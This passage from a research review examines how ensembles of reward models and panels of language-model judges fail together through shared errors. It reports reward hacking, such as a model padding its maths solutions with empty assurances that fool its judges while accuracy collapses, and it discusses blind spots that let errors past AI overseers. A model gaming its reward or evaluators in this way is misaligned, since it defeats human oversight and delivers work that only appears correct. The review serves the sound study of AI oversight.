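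Eisenstein and colleagues add an explanation from earlier work on neural networks. The models in an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, but they can all be wrong in the same way about examples far from anything in their training data. Reward hacking pushes a chatbot towards such examples. A measure of disagreement may therefore be least informative where the chatbot has changed most.

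Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, have since explained this pattern mathematically. Ideal training with a drift penalty of strength β multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward score. With β = 0.5, if the reward model overrates an answer by three points, the odds of that answer over a correctly scored one become about 400 times too high. If only one of five models overrates it and training uses the mean score, the overrating shrinks to 0.6 points and the factor to about 3.3. If all five overrate it by three points, the factor is 400 again. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble grows, the trained chatbot approaches the one that the average reward model would produce, which is the desired chatbot only if the models' errors average out to zero.

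### What later work has confirmed

Both 2023 studies used models that are tiny by current standards, but their shared finding that ensembles reduce reward hacking has held up. Coste and colleagues also concluded that cautious rules practically eliminate reward hacking in best-of-n sampling, but this did not hold in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests with human preference data. No one seems to have repeated the direct comparison of pretraining seeds at modern scale, probably because it requires pretraining the same model several times.

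Indirect evidence suggests that pretraining has a lasting effect on reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When the models scored one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is, the one based on Google's Gemma ranked variations of "Love" highest, and the one based on Meta's Llama ranked "Freedom" highest. In the researchers' own training runs, the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early and then stopped closing. Largely removing it took roughly 100,000 or more human comparisons, and a similar gap with models based on Alibaba's Qwen remained even then. Fine-tuning copies of one base model therefore gives them all much the same bias. But the base models in this study differed in far more than their random seeds,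 and the study did not test whether combining them prevents reward hacking.

Developers still often use the kind of ensemble that takes less compute. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes ensembles as the main way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty, and the models in the simplest ensembles differ only in their random seeds. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced the compute further by putting three scoring layers on one shared model, which did about as well as three full models. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement between reward models trained with different seeds or data to detect unfamiliar answers.

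Other researchers have looked for improvements that don't require more ensemble members. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a reward model that outputs a range of possible scores with their probabilities. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model as the chatbot changed reduced reward hacking, but the improvement levelled off after about three rounds and the problem never disappeared.

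*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* also tested five existing reward models on school mathematics problems with known answers. The models chose among 32 attempts by a weak language model. Ensembles of five picked a correct attempt 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, and no other rule for combining scores performed measurably differently from the plain mean. In a related test, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes.

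Some developers have replaced reward models with language models prompted to judge answers, which makes it easier to mix model families. *Judging the Judges* (2026) trains on the scores of several such judges and uses the spread between them as part of the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trains on one judge's scores and checks the results with a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, giving credit only when all three agree. The chatbot is never trained against the panel, so it has less opportunity to exploit errors that the panel's members share.

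Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran the most direct test of mixed families during training in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a small language model on school mathematics without showing it or its judge the correct answers. The reward was the judge's estimated probability that a solution was correct. When the model judged its own work, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but with longer training accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct.

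Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the verdicts of four judges from different families: the model itself, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral. The reward became steadier, but accuracy collapsed again because the model learned phrases that most of the judges accepted. They did not try the minimum rule, which might have delayed the collapse if one judge had kept rejecting those phrases. Outside evidence did prevent the collapse. When the judge had the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly, and with 10% it remained stable.

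## Whether different language models make the same mistakes

Rentschler and Roberts's four judges came from different model families, but most of them accepted the same empty phrases. Two large studies from 2025 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Both used public leaderboards, which give many models the same questions and publish their answers.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

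Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed three sets of answers in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In the first, 349 models had answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions for a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the second, 71 models had answered 14,042 for HELM, a leaderboard from Stanford University. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fit each of 30 job descriptions (1,800 pairs).

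Researchers took leaderboard questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong option.

| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected from random choice among wrong options | Pairs above that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 42.3% | 12.7% | 100% |
| HELM | 60% | 33.3% | 97.5% |

Random choice produces fewer matches on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four.

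Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two models.

A regression showed how much each shared characteristic added to this agreement with the others held fixed. On the Hugging Face data, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, where architecture information is patchy, a shared developer added 2.2 points. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on HELM.

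In the résumé ratings, having the same developer made no clear difference to how strongly two models' errors were correlated. Two models of average accuracy from different developers had an error correlation of about 0.65. However, the researchers measured errors against their own ratings of 450 of the pairs, so wherever those ratings were unusual, all the models would have seemed wrong on the same pairs.

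The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how alike the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. A mathematics question might offer one wrong answer that results from a common slip and two that are absurd. Models that err independently would still mostly pick the first. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that more accurate models may be especially likely to choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

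Shared mistakes make grading by models less accurate, whatever causes them. When the researchers used one model's answers as the key for grading other models, a wrong answer that both models gave counted as correct. Each grading model therefore overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own developer. It understated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own were wrong.

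The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. With 20 different language models doing the ranking, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, so shared mistakes account for only part of the difference.

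### CAPA, step by step

The rate at which two models choose the same wrong answer doesn't show how often both are wrong in the first place. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two in a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

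Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and each model gets 70 right.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 60 | 10 |
| Model A wrong | 10 | 20, with the same wrong option on 14 |

The models give the same answer on the 60 questions that both get right and on 14 that both get wrong, so the observed agreement is 74%.

The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same 70% accuracy would give the same answer. They would both be right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. With three wrong options to choose from, they would pick the same one in a third of those cases, or 3% of all questions, which brings the expected agreement to 52%.

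CAPA is then (0.74 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.46. The subtraction removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce, and the division expresses the remainder as a fraction of its largest possible value. A CAPA of 0 means two models agree as often as independent ones would, and a negative value means they agree less often.

The full version uses the probability that each model gives to each option, instead of only its top choice. If p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities that the two models give to option o, then

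observed agreement = average over questions of Σ p₁(o)·p₂(o)

expected agreement = p̄₁·p̄₂ + (1−p̄₁)·(1−p̄₂)·(average of 1/(n−1))

where p̄ is the average probability a model gives to the right option and n is the number of options. If one model splits its probability 51% to 49% between two options and another splits it 49% to 51%, their top choices differ. But their agreement is 0.51 × 0.49 + 0.49 × 0.51, or about 50%, because they nearly agree that the question is a toss-up. This has a side effect. Two identical models that are both unsure also score only about 50%, so CAPA can rise merely because models become more confident.

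### Biased judges, better students and a trend with capability

Goel and colleagues first used CAPA to test whether judges favour models that resemble them. Nine models judged the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. On average, a judge's scores had a correlation of 0.84 with its similarity to each model. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Part of the correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges. When the researchers held accuracy fixed, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Choosing a judge from another company therefore doesn't guarantee impartiality.

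In another experiment, with 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, larger models learned from smaller models' answers. Researchers use this setup as a stand-in for people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the 79.2% that their smaller teachers had after training on the task. The larger models gained more on tasks where they differed more from their teachers. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the difference in accuracy between the two models.

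To see where the gains came from, the researchers trained a second copy of each student on the true answers. On questions that the teacher got right and this copy got wrong, the student was right 42% of the time, compared with about 12% when the teacher and the copy were both wrong. Some of the gains therefore came from knowledge the teacher had and the student lacked. This is encouraging for advocates of diversity because it shows that different models can know different things even when one is much larger.

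The third result is less encouraging, because CAPA was higher among more accurate models. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. On one of the two tests, CAPA rose with accuracy in all 14 subjects. The trend also appeared when they used only each model's top choice, so growing confidence does not fully explain it. Another measure, which compares the models' full probabilities without adjusting for accuracy, showed no trend.

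Fine-tuning may be part of the cause. The trend was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, possibly because developers use similar examples for this training. Falcon 3 and Llama 3.1, which come from different developers, had a CAPA of 0.04 without this training and 0.17 with it. A different architecture did not clearly reduce the similarity. An instruction-trained Falcon model that uses the Mamba architecture still had a CAPA of 0.11 with its conventional counterpart.

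However, a higher CAPA does not mean that more mistakes get past both models. The two models in the worked example are both wrong on the same 20% of questions, while two models that are each wrong on 10% can share mistakes on at most 10%, even if their CAPA is higher. As models grow more alike, each can catch a smaller share of the other's remaining mistakes.

### Hard questions or shared blind spots

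Models might fail together because some questions are hard, as programs do in Eckhardt and Lee's model. CAPA does not correct for this, since its expected agreement assumes that a model is equally likely to be right on every question. Suppose two models are right 95% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 45% of the time on a hard half, and err independently within each half. Each is right 70% of the time overall, as before. Their CAPA is 0.17, even though their errors are correlated only because some questions are harder than others. If each question also has one tempting wrong option that both models choose whenever they err, CAPA rises to 0.39.

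To check for this, Goel and colleagues grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly. CAPA was about the same at every level, though slightly higher for the hardest questions, and they concluded that difficulty does not explain the trend with capability. But the check does not show how much agreement would remain overall if the expected agreement accounted for each question's difficulty.

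Item response theory, which testing organisations use to score exams, offers a way to do that. In one common form,

probability that model j answers question i correctly = Φ(aᵢ·θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier questions, aᵢ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the result into a probability. The residual is the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) minus this probability. If two models both fail a question that each had a 90% chance of getting right, their residuals are −0.9 and the product is 0.81. If each had only a 10% chance, the product is 0.01. Shared failures on questions that the formula rates as hard therefore contribute almost nothing to the correlation between residuals.

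Zinner's working paper *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (2026) applied a similar adjustment to 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median CAPA was 0.498, and the median correlation between residuals was −0.018. Zinner concludes that the difficulty of the questions could explain most of the shared failure. But the two medians are not on the same scale, because CAPA counts matching answers and the correlation only reflects whether models were right. Only about 4% of model pairs had enough questions in common to compare. In a further test of ten models on 1,500 new questions, Zinner found a small positive dependence of 0.068 between models of different families.

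Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) made a cleaner comparison in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, using data from the same two leaderboards as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg had also worked on. They fitted the formula once treating all questions as equally hard and once with a separate difficulty for each. Letting difficulty vary made the correlations between models much weaker, and turned some on HELM from strongly positive to slightly negative.

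They then showed why this is inconclusive. The formula infers which questions are hard only from the models' answers, so it treats questions in a blind spot that all the models share as hard questions. When Jo and colleagues fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, the correlations between them almost disappeared, although these models probably share much of their design and training. The correlations returned as the researchers added models from other developers, because questions that had seemed hard turned out to be hard mainly for OpenAI's models. Similarly, forty simple programs of one type that predict people's incomes seemed unrelated until the researchers added programs of other types.

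One reason to expect this is that the usual way of fitting the formula sets each question's difficulty so that the predicted number of correct answers matches the actual number. The residuals for a question then add up to about zero across the models, so if some pairs of models have positive correlations, others must have negative ones. A typical correlation near zero, such as Zinner's, is roughly what this method would produce even if the models shared many blind spots.

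Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain away any correlation. In the extreme case, the formula gives each question a separate difficulty for each model, which leaves no correlation unexplained. They therefore advise researchers to decide beforehand which causes of agreement to treat as normal, test several reasonable baselines, and include a wide range of models.

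Jo and colleagues followed their own advice and looked for patterns that a single scale of ability could not explain. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters, which reflected who had built the models and what they were built from more closely than which subjects they were good at. The researchers take this as evidence of real dependence. On HELM, they found no such clusters and could not tell whether the models were independent or were all so similar that no difference showed.

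Other researchers have adjusted for difficulty in different ways and still found dependence. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) describes a cluster of models whose scores on 62 tasks had an average correlation of 0.90, which fell only to 0.84 after adjusting for each question's average score. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) adjusts for difficulty when counting joint failures, and reports strong dependence within families such as Llama and some across families. This dependence was associated with judges approving too many answers.

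*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared each pair among 38 models with the other 36. Those 36 models' wrong answers to a question show how tempting each wrong option is, which corrects the weakness in Kim and colleagues' baseline. A blind spot common to all 38 models also raises the baseline, so this method shows only which pairs are more alike than usual.

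Tieman and Markou chose groups of five models whose replies to unrelated prompts differed most in structure. These groups, answering by majority vote, got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups. The difficulty of the questions therefore can't explain all shared errors, but choosing more dissimilar models removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers.

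### Measurements on newer models

The two 2025 studies used models that are now old. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models that were current in June 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average error correlation was 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. Errors were only slightly more correlated within model families than between them, at 0.53 versus 0.46 on the easier tests and 0.40 versus 0.38 on the harder one.

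On the easier tests, the best model was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 96.7% of the time, so a program that always sent each question to a model that answered it correctly could have removed more than half of the best model's errors. Chen trained several programs to do this and also tried using a language model, but none achieved more than about a tenth of the possible gain. The questions contained little information about which model would be right when the models disagreed.

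Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems, an all-miss rate of 5.2%. A statistical model that Chen fitted to the correlations between all pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because 17 is a small number, and because an error in the answer key could make every model seem to fail on a problem. Still, the gap shows that an all-miss rate calculated from pairwise correlations can be far too low.

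Models also make the same mistakes on questions that aren't multiple-choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates, with no wrong options to choose from. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 answers from different models counted as only 1.65 independent votes. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than others. Excluding the 5.5% of questions that an audit flagged as possibly having a wrong answer key changed the result very little.

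Models' errors are even more correlated in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research. But forecasting errors can coincide without anyone making a mistake. If three forecasters correctly put the chance of an event at 70% and it doesn't happen, all three have the same error. This affects human forecasters too, so the gap between models and humans may still be meaningful, although the human figures come from different questions.

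### What the cause means for people who rely on the reviewers

The number of flaws that get through doesn't depend on why the models share errors. Suppose 100 programs each contain a security flaw, and every available model misses the same ten and finds the rest. Under item response theory, those ten flaws would count as extremely hard and the others as extremely easy, leaving no correlation between the models' residuals. The ten flaws would still get through no matter how many of the models a safety team used. The team therefore needs the shared-miss rate or the all-miss rate, unadjusted for difficulty.

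Gorbett and colleagues calculated how often a second model would catch the first one's errors. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to read its verdict on a claim. When the more accurate of two models accepted a false claim, the other disagreed only about 40% of the time. In the remaining cases both models accepted the claim, so comparing their verdicts would not have revealed the error.

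The cause of shared mistakes matters for choosing a remedy. A human reviewer may help with a question that is hard only for language models, but probably not with one that is hard for everyone. Researchers can't distinguish these cases using a difficulty estimate that comes only from language models. They would also need to know how well people answer the same questions.

Researchers can also find some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. On three sets of such pairs, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. The check misses errors when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one,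 because those answers contain no contradiction.

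## Panels of language-model judges

AI developers often have language models grade the output of other models, because human graders are slow and expensive. A panel is an ensemble of such judges. In early 2024, most evaluations of this kind relied on a single large model, usually OpenAI's GPT-4, and the first arguments for panels were criticisms of this practice.

### Three small judges against GPT-4

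In *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues at the AI company Cohere proposed a panel of smaller models from different families. They combined Cohere's Command R with Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In one set of tests, the judges saw a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and marked that answer right or wrong. The panel's verdict was its majority vote, and human graders marked the same answers.

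The table shows each judge's agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa. Like CAPA, kappa corrects for chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
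| Panel of the three small models | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel agreed with people more than GPT-4 did on all three sets of questions, and more than any of its own members did on two. Its ranking of chatbots had a correlation of 0.917 with one based on public votes, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4's ranking. GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, whereas the public had ranked it fourth. Running all three small models cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4.

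GPT-4 was a weak baseline on the factual questions, however. The judges only had to check whether an answer matched the reference, and Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 relied too much on its own knowledge. When they told it not to overthink, its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725, closing more than two thirds of the gap to the panel.

The argument about favouritism has better support. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that judges from four model families favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, so a panel drawn from one family would bias the results toward that family.

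### Nine judges worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a larger panel contains. The nine judges came from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Kohli tested them on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it picks the more plausible of two explanations. Every item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common label as correct.

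The effective number of votes comes from comparing the panel with a smaller group of independent judges. Give each judge an error score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose that these scores all have the same variance v, and that any two judges have an error correlation of ρ. The sum of k scores then has a variance made up of k individual variances and k(k−1) covariances of ρv each. Dividing by k² gives the variance of their average:

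variance of the average = (v/k)·(1 + (k−1)ρ)

The average of m independent scores would have a variance of v/m. The two are equal when

m = k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

On MNLI the average correlation ρ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. Adding judges of the same kind cannot raise this number above 1/ρ, which is 2.56 here. Panels of five of the nine judges were worth 1.96 votes on average, so the other four added only 0.22.

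Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority vote would have been if the same judges had erred independently. The table includes a fourth test, RewardBench, in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Best single judge | Panel's majority vote | Majority vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
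| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel fell 22.0 points short of independent voting on MNLI, 14.0 on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI. It beat the best judge only on MNLI, by a margin that could be due to chance.

Item difficulty explains little of this shortfall. Kohli measured difficulty by how much the human annotators disagreed, and estimated each judge's error rates separately for items with low, medium and high disagreement. Difficulty accounted for 6.8% of the shortfall on MNLI, or 13.5% with ten levels of disagreement instead of three. Jo and colleagues identified a problem with estimating difficulty from models' answers, which is that it hides the blind spots that models share. Kohli's measure avoids this problem because it comes from people.

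All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so an operator would have seen a unanimous verdict. The judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9% of them.

Some of these errors are debatable. On the 51 items, an average of 35% of the human annotators chose the panel's answer, and on 22 of those items no label had the support of half the annotators. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

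Rewording the prompt, reordering the labels and making the judges' answers more random didn't help either, leaving the number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy to 69.2%, possibly because the models reason in similar ways.

### Why cleverer vote counting fails

If some judges are better than others, a weighted vote might be more accurate than a simple majority. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers, which raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2% and made no difference on the other datasets.

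The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from how often the judge agrees with the others, so it needs no known answers. It then gives reliable judges more weight. It closed about a tenth of the shortfall on AlphaNLI but lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. The method assumes that judges err independently, so it treats agreement as a sign of accuracy and gives judges more weight when they make the same mistakes.

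A third method gives less weight to judges whose errors resemble other judges' errors. It closed 20.6% of the shortfall on RewardBench, but on AlphaNLI it lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 86.2%. Reweighting cannot correct the 51 items that every judge got wrong.

### The human comparison

People appear to make less similar mistakes than language models do. Kohli simulated human panels by drawing ten human labels at random for each item, and these panels were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08 to 0.16, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the language models.

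This estimate favours people. Labels drawn at random from a large pool can coincide only because some items have a more obvious answer than others. Ten real annotators who worked on every item might also share an education or misread the instructions in the same way, which this simulation would not detect. The comparison does show that item difficulty, as people experience it, produces much less correlation than the models have.

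### Compared with which judge?

Kohli's results don't contradict those of Verga and colleagues, because the two studies compare their panels against different single judges. Verga and colleagues used GPT-4, the judge that most teams would have used without testing it. Kohli incorrectly describes this baseline as the average judge. Kohli's baseline is the best of the nine judges, which a team can identify only with items whose answers are known.

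Kohli's nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel's 72.0% was 4.5 points better than a randomly picked judge would score on average. A panel would therefore help a team with no labelled examples, but a team that can label a few hundred may do better to find its best judge and use only that one, as the 6.5-point difference on SNLI suggests.

*SLMJury* (2026) found a similar pattern when it tested how well small language models judge whether answers are correct. The best of the ten possible three-model juries drawn from its top five judges scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, and required three times as much computation. Letting models debate before the verdict lowered scores. The best debate scored 87.04%, 0.77 points below the same model on its own.

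### A panel that beat all its members

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that did beat its best judge. The Amazon researchers wanted to check labels on 12,726 product descriptions in four languages. For example, given a text about a laptop stand with a "Silver Finish", a judge should mark the colour silver as correct, black as incorrect, and any weight as unknown if the text doesn't mention weight. Seven models from different families each judged every description with three prompts, giving 21 judge configurations.

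The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 configurations were equivalent to 21/(1 + 20 × 0.36) = 2.6 independent votes. But the panel's majority vote was right 95.2% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration. The table gives average accuracy for panels of each kind.

| Panel | Configurations | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one prompt | 1 | 88.0% |
| One model, three prompts | 3 | 89.9% |
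| Three models, one prompt | 3 | 91.8% |
| Seven models, one prompt | 7 | 93.2% |
| Seven models, three prompts | 21 | 95.2% |

Three models from different families, all given the same prompt, did better than one model given three prompts, with the same number of judgments. Scarinci and colleagues conclude that diversity of model families matters more than diversity of prompts. But each family had only one model, so the experiment can't show whether different models from the same family would have done as well.

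The panel's lead is also less certain than it looks. For 88.9% of the products, the researchers accepted the original label without human review because the panel's majority agreed with it, so the panel was automatically scored as correct. An expert who checked 400 of these labels found 12 wrong, which implies that about 2% of the whole dataset is mislabeled. Correcting those labels would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93% and could raise or lower the best single judge's score. But a second expert found only five wrong labels among the same 400.

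Even with this caveat, the result contrasts sharply with SNLI, where Kohli's panel had almost the same error correlation, 0.354, but finished 6.5 points behind its best judge. The effective number of votes cannot predict which panels will beat their members, because it depends only on how often pairs of judges err together. For example, suppose three judges answer 100 yes-or-no questions, each gets 12 wrong, and any two share six mistakes. The error correlation is then 0.43 and the effective number of votes is 1.6, but the number of mistakes all three share can still vary widely.

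| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that one judge gets wrong | 18 | 0 |
| Questions that two judges get wrong | 0 | 18 |
| Questions that all three get wrong | 6 | 0 |
| Majority vote wrong | 6% | 18% |
| All-miss rate | 6% | 0% |

Each judge alone is wrong 12% of the time. A majority vote lowers the error rate to 6% in panel A and raises it to 18% in panel B. In panel A, judges make half of their mistakes alone, and the other two outvote them. In panel B, whenever one judge is wrong, exactly one other is too, and together they outvote the third. If the judges instead had to catch dangerous answers, under an any-objection rule that rejects an answer when at least one judge objects, panel B would catch all of them and panel A would miss 6%.

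When judges are more accurate, one that errs is more likely to be the only one wrong. This probably helped the Amazon panel, whose configurations were wrong 12% of the time on average, compared with 32% for Kohli's judges on MNLI. Pairwise figures understate how often all the judges miss, by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on several of Chen's tests with open-ended answers.

### Choosing the members

Larger panels of the same kind add little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated Kohli's measurement on the same three datasets with 32 judges and found that they were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes. Kohli's nine judges were worth more, so the judges in the larger panel must have had more similar errors on average.

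However, the number of votes a panel is worth depends on how that number is defined, so a figure means little without its definition. Li and colleagues also asked how well the judges' votes reproduced the split among people, such as 60% for one label and 40% for another. A small random sample of people reproduces that split only roughly, with a squared error inversely proportional to the sample's size. By this standard, the 32 judges did as well as 2.3 people on MNLI, 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI. A third calculation, based on how varied the judges' departures from the human split were, gave between 4.2 and 6.5.

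Model families are a poor guide to which judges make different errors. In Kohli's panel, the error correlation was only 0.047 higher within families than between them, and the three most similar pairs all crossed family lines. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while Gemini and the smaller of the two Llama models correlated at 0.16. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was worth 1.93 votes, slightly fewer than the average panel of seven.

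Choosing the most accurate judges isn't ideal either, because they tend to duplicate one another. Removing any one of six judges made Kohli's panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues tested every possible panel of five and seven from their 32 judges, on the three datasets and on a set of possibly toxic comments. In all eight combinations of dataset and panel size, replacing one or two members of the panel of most accurate judges was enough to make it both more accurate and more varied. The judges removed had ranked between first and sixth in individual accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd.

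The panels improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and part of that gain may be luck because the researchers chose and scored the panels on the same items. Finding such a panel also requires labelled examples.

### Panels that judge safety

Most of these tests concern logical inference, facts or shopping, but developers also use panels to judge whether chatbots behave safely. *AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends 12,000 prompts to a chatbot and has an ensemble of models decide which responses break the benchmark's rules. MLCommons uses several judges because a single one might favour its own developer's chatbot. It combines their verdicts using a method that misses few violations but raises many false alarms, because most of the chatbots it tests seldom break the rules and each violation matters. It keeps the exact method and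 the list of judges secret so that developers cannot train chatbots to satisfy them. This secrecy also prevents outsiders from measuring how often the judges make the same mistakes.

A panel may be less dependable on some kinds of harm than on others. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that language models were fairly reliable at recognising overt harm such as violence but unreliable on unsafe financial advice. The judges often disagreed about the same output.

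Two studies of mental-health conversations show how much the quality of each judge on a panel matters. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) worked with psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no criteria for replies to users with psychosis, such as whether a reply validates a delusion. Two people and three language models applied the criteria to 64 replies. Compared with the verdicts the two people settled on, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, Qwen 0.68, Kimi 0.56, and the majority vote of the three models 0.74. The panel nearly matched its best member, which is useful if nobody knows beforehand which judge is best.

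*aipsy-judge* describes a case where averaging did more harm. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 3,000 chatbot messages from mental-health, companionship and coaching conversations. Gemini flagged 9.7% of the replies to users in crisis as failures, while Claude flagged 30.8%. On a scale of 0 to 5, Gemini also scored messages from its own model family almost a point higher than the other two judges did. When all three scores counted equally, Gemini's leniency carried over into the average.

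Gemini added the most diversity to the panel by most measures, since it disagreed with the other two judges more than they disagreed with each other. But a judge can also differ from the rest by being worse. Using the lowest score instead of the mean would have prevented a lenient judge from offsetting the others' low scores for a dangerous reply, but it would also have caused more false alarms. The evidence that Gemini was too lenient comes from a single psychologist, who also helped design the scoring system, so it is better evidence of the direction of Gemini's error than of its precise rate. The three judges mostly agreed on the simpler question of whether a message signalled a crisis at all.

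### Why accuracy can matter more than family

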